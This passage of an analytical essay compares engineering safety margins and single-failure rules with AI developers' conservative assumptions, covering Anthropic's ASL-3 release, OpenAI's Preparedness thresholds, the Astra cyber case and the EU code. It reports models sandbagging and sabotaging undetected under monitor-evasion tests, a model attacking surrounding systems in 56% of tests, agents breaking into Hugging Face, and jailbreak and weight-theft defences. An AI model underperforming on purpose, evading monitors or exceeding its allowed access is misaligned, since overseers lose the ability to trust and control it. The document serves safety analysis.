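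The FAA's remarks support this reading. It says that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. Under the exception to the single-failure rule, designers may leave out a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not occur, but they may not use probabilistic methods to reach that judgement.

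The FAA treats any set of failures as one failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. If two flight computers share a power supply, losing that supply counts as a single failure, and the aircraft must survive the loss of both computers.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, which leaves the aircraft one failure away from disaster. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules after accidents involving such hidden failures. In a worked example from the agency's guide, a backup fails four times in a million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach 0.4%. The part it backs up has a one in four million chance of failing on a 2.5-hour flight. The chance of both failing can therefore reach one in a billion, but the design is still unacceptable because the new rule limits the chance of the hidden failure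 to 0.1%. Checking the backup every 250 hours would just meet that limit.

The single-failure rule applies only to failures that someone has classed as catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed this malfunction as less severe because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it, so the rule did not prevent the design. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On instructions from Congress, the FAA now puts more emphasis in its guide on documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures.

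### Different factors for different loads

Aircraft engineers multiply nearly every load on the structure by the same factor, 1.5. Building engineers use larger factors for loads that are harder to predict, and they also scale down the material strength used in their calculations. American engineers call this method load and resistance factor design.

Suppose a steel rod holds up part of a floor. The dead load, which is the weight of the building itself, is 100 kilonewtons. The live load, which includes people and furniture, is 50. One of the standard combinations is 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load:

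1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 50 = 200.

The engineer therefore designs for 200 kilonewtons, although the expected load is 150. If the dead load were 50 and the live load 100, the expected total would still be 150 but the design load would be 220, because engineers can predict the weight of concrete better than the size of a crowd.

The engineer then counts only 90% of the rod's calculated strength against permanent stretching and 75% against snapping. To carry 200, the rod needs a calculated strength of 222 against stretching and 267 against snapping, or about 1.5 and 1.8 times the expected load. The margin is larger for snapping because it gives less warning.

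Engineers sometimes make a design safer by assuming a building is lighter than they expect. When wind pulls up on a roof, the roof's weight helps hold it down, so engineers multiply that weight, called the dead load, by 0.9. If the roof weighs 100 units and the wind pulls up with a force of 95, they count on only 90 and must tie the roof down.

Committees chose these factors by studying existing buildings that seemed safe and economical, and aimed for about the same reliability with less variation. Larsen and Raju report that this took seven years of research for steel buildings. The committees measured reliability with an index:

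β = ln(R / Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²).

R is the average strength and Q the average load. V_R and V_Q are their coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). The target index was 3.0 for beams and columns and 4.5 for the connections between them. If strength and load follow log-normal distributions, an index of 3.0 means about a 1 in 740 chance of failure.

If strength varies by 15% and load by 18%, the average strength must be about twice the average load to reach a reliability index of 3.0. If the load varied by 36% instead, the average strength would have to be 3.2 times the average load. Engineers who can measure their uncertainty can therefore calculate how much extra margin it requires.

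NASA used a similar idea for the Space Shuttle's external tank. Engineers applied a safety factor of 1.25 to steady, predictable loads such as thrust, and 1.4 to the rest. When 80% of the load was predictable, the combined factor was 1.28. This and other changes took 6,000 pounds off the tank.

### Why safety factors survive

Engineers might not need safety factors if they can calculate the probability of failure. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues for replacing them. Strength and load both vary, so the ratio between them varies too, and no single value has much meaning. On this view, only the probability of failure is a rational measure of safety.

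In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) compared the aims of probabilistic design and safety factors with what each can achieve, and concluded that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure would help. In most applications, however, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

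This is a convincing reason to keep some protection that does not depend on probabilities, but a multiplier is not always the right kind. In 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new London tower block, blew out a supporting wall. One corner of the building collapsed from top to bottom, and four people died. Stronger floors would have helped little, because the building had no other way to carry the load once the wall was gone.

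British rules then began requiring tall buildings to survive the loss of a supporting part, or the part to be strong enough to withstand an explosion. Engineers still use this kind of robustness design alongside reliability analysis, as Vrouwenvelder notes in *Reliability based structural design*. Robustness design is similar to aviation's single-failure rule because the designer assumes the loss, however likely it is.

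Engineers also keep using safety factors because they are easy to apply. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe them as methods for making decisions from incomplete data rather than standards of what is right. An aircraft may fly safely with a factor of 1.5 even if 1.5 was not the best choice.

### Time on a flight computer

A flight computer runs many tasks, and each must finish before its deadline. Engineers therefore need to know the longest time each task could take, called its worst-case execution time. This is hard to find exactly because a task's running time depends on the path the processor takes through the program and on what its fast memory holds. Engineers use a cautious upper estimate and reserve that much time whenever the task runs. The task usually finishes early, so much of the reserved time is left unused or given to less important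 work.

Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, examined three aircraft computer systems for Honeywell. In the first, engineers had reserved 93% of the processor's time, but the longest times they had measured added up to 80%. In the other two, they had reserved 80% and 93%, but the longest measured times added up to 57% and 59%.

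Vestal's remedy uses aviation's grading of software by the harm an error could do. An error at level A could destroy the aircraft, while one at level D causes inconvenience at worst. Vestal gives each task several estimates of its running time, which are longer for levels that demand more confidence. To check that a level A task will meet its deadline, engineers use the level A estimates for every task that could delay it. For a level B task, they use the shorter level B estimates.

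In an example based on Vestal's, a level A task controls the aircraft and a level B task updates a display. The control task runs every 4 milliseconds and takes 1 millisecond on both the level A and level B estimates. The display task runs every 2 milliseconds and takes 1 millisecond on the level B estimate but 2 milliseconds on the level A estimate. If level A estimates are used for both tasks, the display task needs the whole processor and the control task needs another quarter of one, so one processor is not enough.

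Under Vestal's method, the control task runs first and finishes in 1 millisecond. The display task then starts after waiting 1 millisecond, runs for 1 millisecond, and finishes exactly at its deadline. If the display task takes 2 milliseconds instead, it will be late, but the control task will still finish on time.

Vestal measured how much longer all the tasks could run before any missed its deadline. The three systems gained 11%, 42% and 59% over the usual method. The first gain came from the new analysis alone. Most of the other two gains came from cutting long critical tasks into short slices, which let those tasks take priority over less critical ones.

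Vestal calls these results suggestive but not conclusive, because the engineers had not recorded separate estimates for each level, so he had to construct them. His data also give little support to his starting assumption that estimates grow more cautious as tasks become more critical. In the one system he describes task by task, engineers had added 15–19% to the measured times of level A tasks, but more than 40% for some level D tasks and nothing for others. They may have tested the level A tasks more thoroughly, so that the measured times were already closer to the true maximum.

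The method also needs a reliable time limit for software that nobody has checked very carefully. The operating system provides one by stopping a task when its time runs out, so engineers can be confident about how long the task can run without trusting the task itself.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers have plenty of statistics on common, minor failures because people use their models so heavily. They can also copy a model exactly and test it a million times, which engineers can't do with a bridge. But they have no record of catastrophes, and they may replace a model within months, whereas an aircraft type may fly for decades. The committees that set safety factors for buildings could look back on generations of buildings that had stood. The National Academies observe that even in civil engineering, rapid innovation leaves less opportunity to learn by trial and error, and AI changes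 much faster.

A safety factor also needs a quantity to multiply. An engineer can calculate what 1.5 times the expected load will do to the metal in a wing, but nobody knows what it would mean for a model to be 1.5 times as deceptive, or how a safeguard would respond. Factors make more sense for things that developers can count. If a company expects 40 alerts a day and employs enough staff to investigate 60, it has a safety factor of 1.5 for the number of alerts, but the extra staff don't help when a problem fails to trigger an alert.

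Unlike attackers and some AI models, the loads on aircraft and buildings do not search for weak points. A wing changes the load on it by bending, but designers can calculate this effect, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to allow for it. The outside events in aviation's system safety rules include gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage, according to definitions restated by the training company Sassofia (2023).

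These gaps call for larger margins when the developer knows what could go wrong but not how badly, as with a building whose loads are unpredictable. For example, a developer can leave a margin in capability tests to allow for improvements after release.

If a developer may have misunderstood how a safeguard could fail, a larger margin may add little, and the developer should have less confidence in any margin. The engineers who used a factor of 2.0 in place of a test made the mistake of relying on a larger margin. Anthropic's monitor, without being made more cautious, flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once it could no longer read the model's excuses.

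The single-failure rule carries over to AI better than the 1.5 factor because it needs neither a probability nor a scale to measure against. A developer can assume that the filter fails, that the monitor fails, or that someone steals an employee's password, and check that none of these alone would allow a catastrophe. Under the FAA's standard, two copies of the same model would count as one part unless the developer could show that they fail independently.

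The arithmetic behind aviation's one-in-a-billion figure applies less well to deliberate attacks. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss about one attack in a million. But an attacker who has found a way past the first can keep using it while working on the second, so the two safeguards may delay a successful attack without making its odds anywhere near as low as one in a million.

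Vestal's idea could also make conservative assumptions less burdensome. A developer could assume that a model is hostile when checking whether it could switch off its own monitoring, and assume its ordinary error rate when checking whether it summarises meetings accurately. As on a flight computer, this works only if something outside the model enforces the boundary between the two jobs. In the security tests that Anthropic investigated in 2026, a configuration error had removed the boundary.

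Larsen and Raju explain that spacecraft engineers generally multiply their early load estimates by at least 1.5, reduce this factor as the design matures, and drop it once they have built the structure and verified their calculations. If the verification is inadequate, they keep a factor. An AI developer could phase out conservative estimates of a model's capabilities in the same way, starting again with each new model. But nobody yet has a test good enough to justify dropping the assumption that a model has hidden aims.

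## How AI developers act on dangers they cannot rule out

Most of AI companies' formal conservative assumptions are about what a model can do, because ability is easier to test than motive. Their policies set capability thresholds, each of which specifies a dangerous ability and the safeguards a model needs if it has that ability. The hard cases are models that score close to a threshold without clearly crossing it.

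By 2025, according to Anthropic, its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for a model if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below. The policy could therefore require these safeguards for a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. It is meant to prevent severe harm, by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

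| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat from start to finish using lab equipment, without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
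| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career assistant | Fully automates AI research |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

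If a model may be sandbagging, the framework also requires testers to either find a way to bring out its real ability or use a conservative upper bound on what it would have scored. But OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure. Sandbagging and the ability to undermine safeguards are therefore on a separate list for further research, although they may be the dangers that most need a conservative assumption.

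### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In early 2025 the company judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this threshold. It could not make the same judgment about Claude Opus 4, which it released that May.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stood in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, went further, telling TIME that someone could try to make something like Covid and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible" (quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic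 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its third level of protection, before it had finished testing whether the model required it. Such tests take longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic called the decision a precautionary measure. It said it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to need practice running them. It did not take the same precaution with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, because that model's scores had not come near the threshold.

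The main safeguard against misuse was separate AI models, called classifiers, that scanned users' messages and Opus 4's replies and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also searched past conversations for attacks they had missed, paid outsiders to report ways to get past the classifiers, and watched online forums where people trade such methods. It aimed to fix new weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

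These safeguards were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's defences, and not to hide single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Experts had told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long time and often fails, so an attacker would need help over many conversations. This is a best estimate rather than a conservative assumption. If one well-chosen answer could get an attacker past the hardest step, the safeguards would be designed for the wrong threat.

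The security measures were meant to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because a thief could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic added more than 100 controls. For example, to get temporary access to the weights, an employee has to use a physical key, give a reason and have a second person approve the request.

Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In a hypothetical case where the weights take up a terabyte, an intruder could copy them in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but would need more than two days at 5 megabytes a second, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary and expected to lower them until it became very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

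Anthropic was less conservative about who might steal the model's weights than about the model itself. ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not governments that target Anthropic specifically, about ten private groups with similar resources, or employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the model would add little to what these attackers could already do, which further testing was supposed to confirm. That makes sense for a government's own weapons programme, but a government that stole the weights could also leak them or pass them on.

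Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. That condition is slightly easier to meet than the rule that led Anthropic to add them. Under that rule, a model just below the threshold would still need the protections because it is not far enough below.

### ChatGPT agent and the open-weight models

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a question in many steps, operate a web browser and run commands on a computer. The company treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said in its launch announcement that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

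According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, OpenAI's Agent model appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who could not say for sure that the model could enable a novice to cause biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections. The safeguards included training the model to refuse requests that might be intended to help make a bioweapon, and flagging suspicious requests for experts to review.

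By OpenAI's definition, the assumption would be wrong if novices did no better with the model than with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting novices try to make a weapon, so testers use harmless substitute tasks. Someone then has to judge how much a good score on those tasks matters.

The assumption soon spread to other models. In August, OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High in biology and chemistry. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity. It first released a model it treated as High in that category in February 2026. A standing assumption saves a company from arguing about every release and gives commercial pressure less chance to influence the decision. But staff may stop asking whether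 the assumption is true, and so stop learning where the danger lies.

OpenAI took a different approach to its open-weight models in August 2025. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards and retrain it, so a filter on OpenAI's servers gives no protection. OpenAI assumed that a capable attacker would do this. To measure what the attacker would get, OpenAI retrained the larger of its two models, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as dangerous as it could.

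The retrained model still fell short of High in both biology and cybersecurity. It did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was also below High. In biology it did slightly better than some other open-weight models, but it didn't advance what such models could do by much. OpenAI released both models.

This is the clearest case of a company measuring a danger instead of guessing at it. OpenAI made a conservative assumption about the attacker, then measured how much harm would follow. The result holds only if OpenAI retrained the model about as well as an attacker could, including one with better methods several years later. If an assumption proves too optimistic, a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, so the case for a wide safety margin is stronger when the weights are released.

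### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. All its earlier models had been at High or below. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to slow down because of what its own model could do.

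OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company isolated the systems in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. The company also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

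On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the assumption was correct and the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended web browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

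By then OpenAI had spent nearly four weeks preparing for the finding, so it needed few new emergency measures. This is a practical advantage of acting on a danger that cannot be ruled out. If the company had waited for proof, Astra would have had weaker controls during those weeks, when it could already do the damage.

However, OpenAI's actions were narrower than its 2025 framework, which required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the right safeguards. OpenAI had stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions for longer, and restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August. Some smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

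OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the new controls were the safeguards the rule required. But that would mean the company was writing the standard while developing the model that had to meet it, though it had known since 2025 that it would need such a standard. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report, says the threshold had been theoretical until then.

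OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had prepared both for hostile users and for the model taking harmful actions without being asked. Against hostile users, it trained Astra to refuse more attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This would not be enough by itself, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added classifiers, made the model stricter with suspicious accounts, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI admitted that these limits would also block some legitimate work on defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

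To test for harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI built a simulated environment based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI still did not assume that Astra would behave well in use. It monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, and can stop it automatically.

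That monitoring has a known weakness, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI has mostly seen this when it told the model to try, and it has found Astra better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. The result still matters for the thresholds, because a low score could be deliberate. Astra's high scores are convincing, since a model cannot fake a working attack, but if a later model of this kind scored low, OpenAI would have good reason to apply its own rule and assume a higher score.

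OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company manages risk in research, internal use and release. The main change, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), is that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. It made this change because the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves. Adding monitoring to isolation is close to aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. The company also wants structured safety documents before it continues any large reinforcement learning run, although OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

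### Companies that write their own rules

A company that sets its own thresholds can also move them. Obsolete reported an example on the day Anthropic released Opus 4. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of protection, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 in the promised detail, although it said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4.

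Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete acknowledged these thresholds but pointed out that the original promise had also covered early-warning tests. The main web page listing changes to the policy did not explicitly mention that the promise had been removed, though a marked-up document linked from it did. Anthropic denied that it could change its commitments at any time, saying that its board has to approve each change after consulting an outside trust.

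Ryan Greenblatt raised a similar complaint that month about security. Days before the release, Anthropic had revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since stopping a determined insider is very hard. But because of the timing, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the requirement because it was wrong or because the company was about to fail to meet it.

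In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular risk reports.

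This argument fits the earlier break-even calculation, in which a safeguard is worth building if p × e × L is greater than C. If rivals will soon build equally dangerous models, one company's pause averts only a small share of the loss, so e is small, while C, the company's lost lead, is large. The argument is much weaker as a reason to loosen security, because a company that prevents the theft of its own weights removes that danger whatever its rivals do. The argument also depends on what rivals would do, which the company has an interest in judging pessimistically.

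OpenAI's framework similarly lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High-capability model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If every company had such a clause, each could cite the others, and standards could fall in steps without anyone deciding to abandon them.

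Some revision is unavoidable, because AI companies wrote these policies before the models existed. The nuclear analysts who run 59 simulations may also be tempted to change their method after seeing the results, so regulators have them fix it beforehand. AI companies could similarly apply changes to a threshold only to models they have not yet tested. This would let them correct mistakes with less suspicion that they had fitted the threshold to a particular model.

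### Slowing down without a threshold

By late 2026 both companies were also slowing down in ways their thresholds did not require. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions", and he thought serious preventative controls were still missing.

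On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another slowdown in an essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January to allow time for work that included improving security. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the sequel to one from September that also called for slower development.

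*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives general reasons for the company's delay. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and that the risks depend on how carefully they do it, but that everything is now happening faster. The company assumed that its security and alignment work might not be ready for whatever the next model turned out to be, and gave that work more time. Amodei did not claim that the model would be dangerous, and he said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

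In 2026 Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because it is not satisfied with its misuse filters. In 2025, by contrast, it released Opus 4 with stronger filters because it could not show that the model was safe without them. Better tests of the model's abilities would have let Anthropic drop its assumption about Opus 4, but the 2026 pause ends when the filters improve, which the company can work on directly. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the pause has ended too soon unless Anthropic says how good the filters have to be.

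Forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated that the 42-day training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the effect.

Lifland expects another measure in Amodei's essay to matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period would have a larger effect than the training delay because it would apply to model after model and slow the research that produces the next one.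 Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by about three and a half to five. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

The number of days of delay doesn't capture its full benefit, because six weeks of security work at Anthropic could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. But Lifland's estimate shows that the delay is not a pause in AI progress. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China, and he wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

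### The safety margin in the EU's code of practice

In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asks companies to make a conservative assumption that they cannot rewrite by themselves. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and it includes a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with it.

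A company that signs has to decide in advance how it will judge whether each serious risk is acceptable, usually by defining levels of capability much like the thresholds above. It must then apply those criteria with a safety margin that suits the risk and allows for three sources of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have proved inaccurate before. And the safeguards may fail because someone bypasses or disables them. If the risk is unacceptable with the margin included, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

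Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. Suppose also that users have found ways to raise such scores by 10 percentage points after release, and that the company's own testers have typically missed another 5. The company should then add the safeguards when a model completes 35% of the tasks in testing. If it later tests more thoroughly and misses less, it can justify a smaller margin, so it has a reason to measure better, as nuclear plants do with their power measurements.

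The code does not specify how large the margin should be, unlike aviation, which uses a safety factor of 1.5. This is sensible for now, since nobody has the decades of experience with AI that engineers drew on to set that number. But a company could choose a margin so small that it changes nothing, so the provision will work only if regulators ask companies to justify their margins and reject weak answers.

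In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the EU's code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore exceed the risk threshold in one document but not the other, and OpenAI would need to follow the stricter of the two for the safety margin in either to offer much protection.

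## What conservative assumptions cost

A company that follows the EU's code may add one margin for what its tests missed, another for improvements after release and a third for safeguards that fail. Each may be reasonable by itself, but if the company multiplies them together, it may plan for a case far more extreme than anybody intended.

### How small margins become large ones

The Safety Case Forum gives the example of radioactive material escaping into the air. To estimate the dose, an analyst multiplies the amount of material by the fraction that would escape and by the fraction that would get through the filters. If the analyst sets each of these three values at ten times its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate.

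Whether 1,000 is too high depends on how uncertain the three values are. Suppose each follows a log-normal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. If the three are independent, they will seldom all be bad in the same accident, so the 95th percentile of the dose is 10 to the power √3, or about 54, times the median. The analyst's figure of 1,000 times the median is more than 18 times higher than that, and covers about 99.8% of accidents instead of the intended 95%.

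Analysts often make conservative assumptions without noticing. The Forum describes a nuclear operator that routinely calculated both a worst-case and a best-estimate dose, which differed by a factor of about 200 for material that people breathe in or swallow. When the operator reviewed its assumptions, it found that the "best estimate" included so many cautious ones that it was conservative enough to use by itself.

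In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) found the same habit in how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the greatest individual risk, it assumed that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It used results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. It converted doses from mice to people by body surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about thirteenfold.

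If an estimate is the product of five independent factors and the analyst doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser also report a study of a dry-cleaning fluid in which analysts considered just two possible values for each of three factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody knew which estimate was closest to the truth, but the standard procedure was to use the highest, and officials usually saw only that figure.

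Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, made a similar complaint about the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The EPA had decided that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed after a clean-up should face a cancer risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris argued that the agency then told analysts to combine so many conservative values that clean-ups would, in effect, have to meet a much stricter standard that nobody had chosen.

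This arithmetic assumes that the inputs are independent. If one cause makes all three values bad together, the 95th percentile of the dose is 1,000 times the median, and the first analyst was right.

AI developers have good reason to worry about this. Suppose an attacker has to get past a model's filter, avoid the company's account checks, obtain correct instructions and then carry them out, and that attackers average a 10% chance at each stage. Multiplying these chances gives one success per 10,000 attackers. A cautious analyst who assumed 50% at each stage would get about 6%, which is 625 times the first estimate. But suppose a tenth of the attackers are experts with an 80% chance at every stage, and the rest have about a 2% chance. The average at each stage is still about 10%, yet about 4% of attackers would succeed. The cautious figure is then only about one and a half times the true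 one.

When inputs are independent, the Forum recommends using roughly the 95th percentile for two of them and the mean for the rest. The table shows this method applied to the first example, where each input's mean is about 2.7 times its median.

| Values used for the three inputs | Calculated dose, compared with the median | Chance that the true dose is higher |
|---|---|---|
| All at the 95th percentile | 1,000 times | 0.2% |
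| Two at the 95th percentile, one at the mean | 266 times | 1.1% |
| One at the 95th percentile, two at the mean | 71 times | 4% |
| All at the mean | 19 times | 11% |

With inputs this uncertain, the Forum's rule still gives about five times the true 95th percentile, and one conservative input would have been enough. The rule is more accurate when there are more inputs and each is less uncertain. For five inputs whose 95th percentiles are twice their medians, it gives 5.2 times the median result, close to the true 95th percentile of 4.7 times. Using the 95th percentile for all five would give 32 times the median result.

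The rule is rough, but it is useful when analysts don't know enough to run a simulation like the nuclear industry's 59 runs. It also means they don't have to defend every input as cautious. The Forum wants the calculation as a whole to be conservative and accepts that an individual input may be slightly optimistic, although analysts may find such an input hard to justify to a reviewer.

### Limiting how many things go wrong at once

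Planners have a similar problem when they add up uncertain quantities. Suppose a team has ten tests to run, each of which should take four days but might take six. It could plan for 40 days and probably finish late, or plan for 60 and probably waste time.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The planner chooses a number, Γ (gamma), and makes a plan that still works if any Γ of the inputs take their worst values while the others stay as expected. With Γ at 3, the team would allow 46 days, which is enough no matter which three tests overrun. Setting Γ to 0 gives the expected case, and 10 gives the worst case.

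The price of robustness is what the planner gives up for this protection. In one of Bertsimas and Sim's examples, a planner chooses from 200 objects of different values without going over a weight limit. Each object may weigh up to 10% more or less than its labeled weight. A planner who trusts the labels can pack objects worth 5,592, but has about an even chance of going over the limit. A planner who assumes that every object is 10% heavier than labeled can never go over the limit, but packs objects worth 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With Γ at about 37, the planner loses only 1.5% and has at most a 0.6% chance of going over.

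So most of the protection required giving up less than a third as much performance as complete protection did. In a later survey, Bertsimas (2011) calls this kind of limit a "budget of uncertainty", which lets designers choose how much performance to trade for protection.

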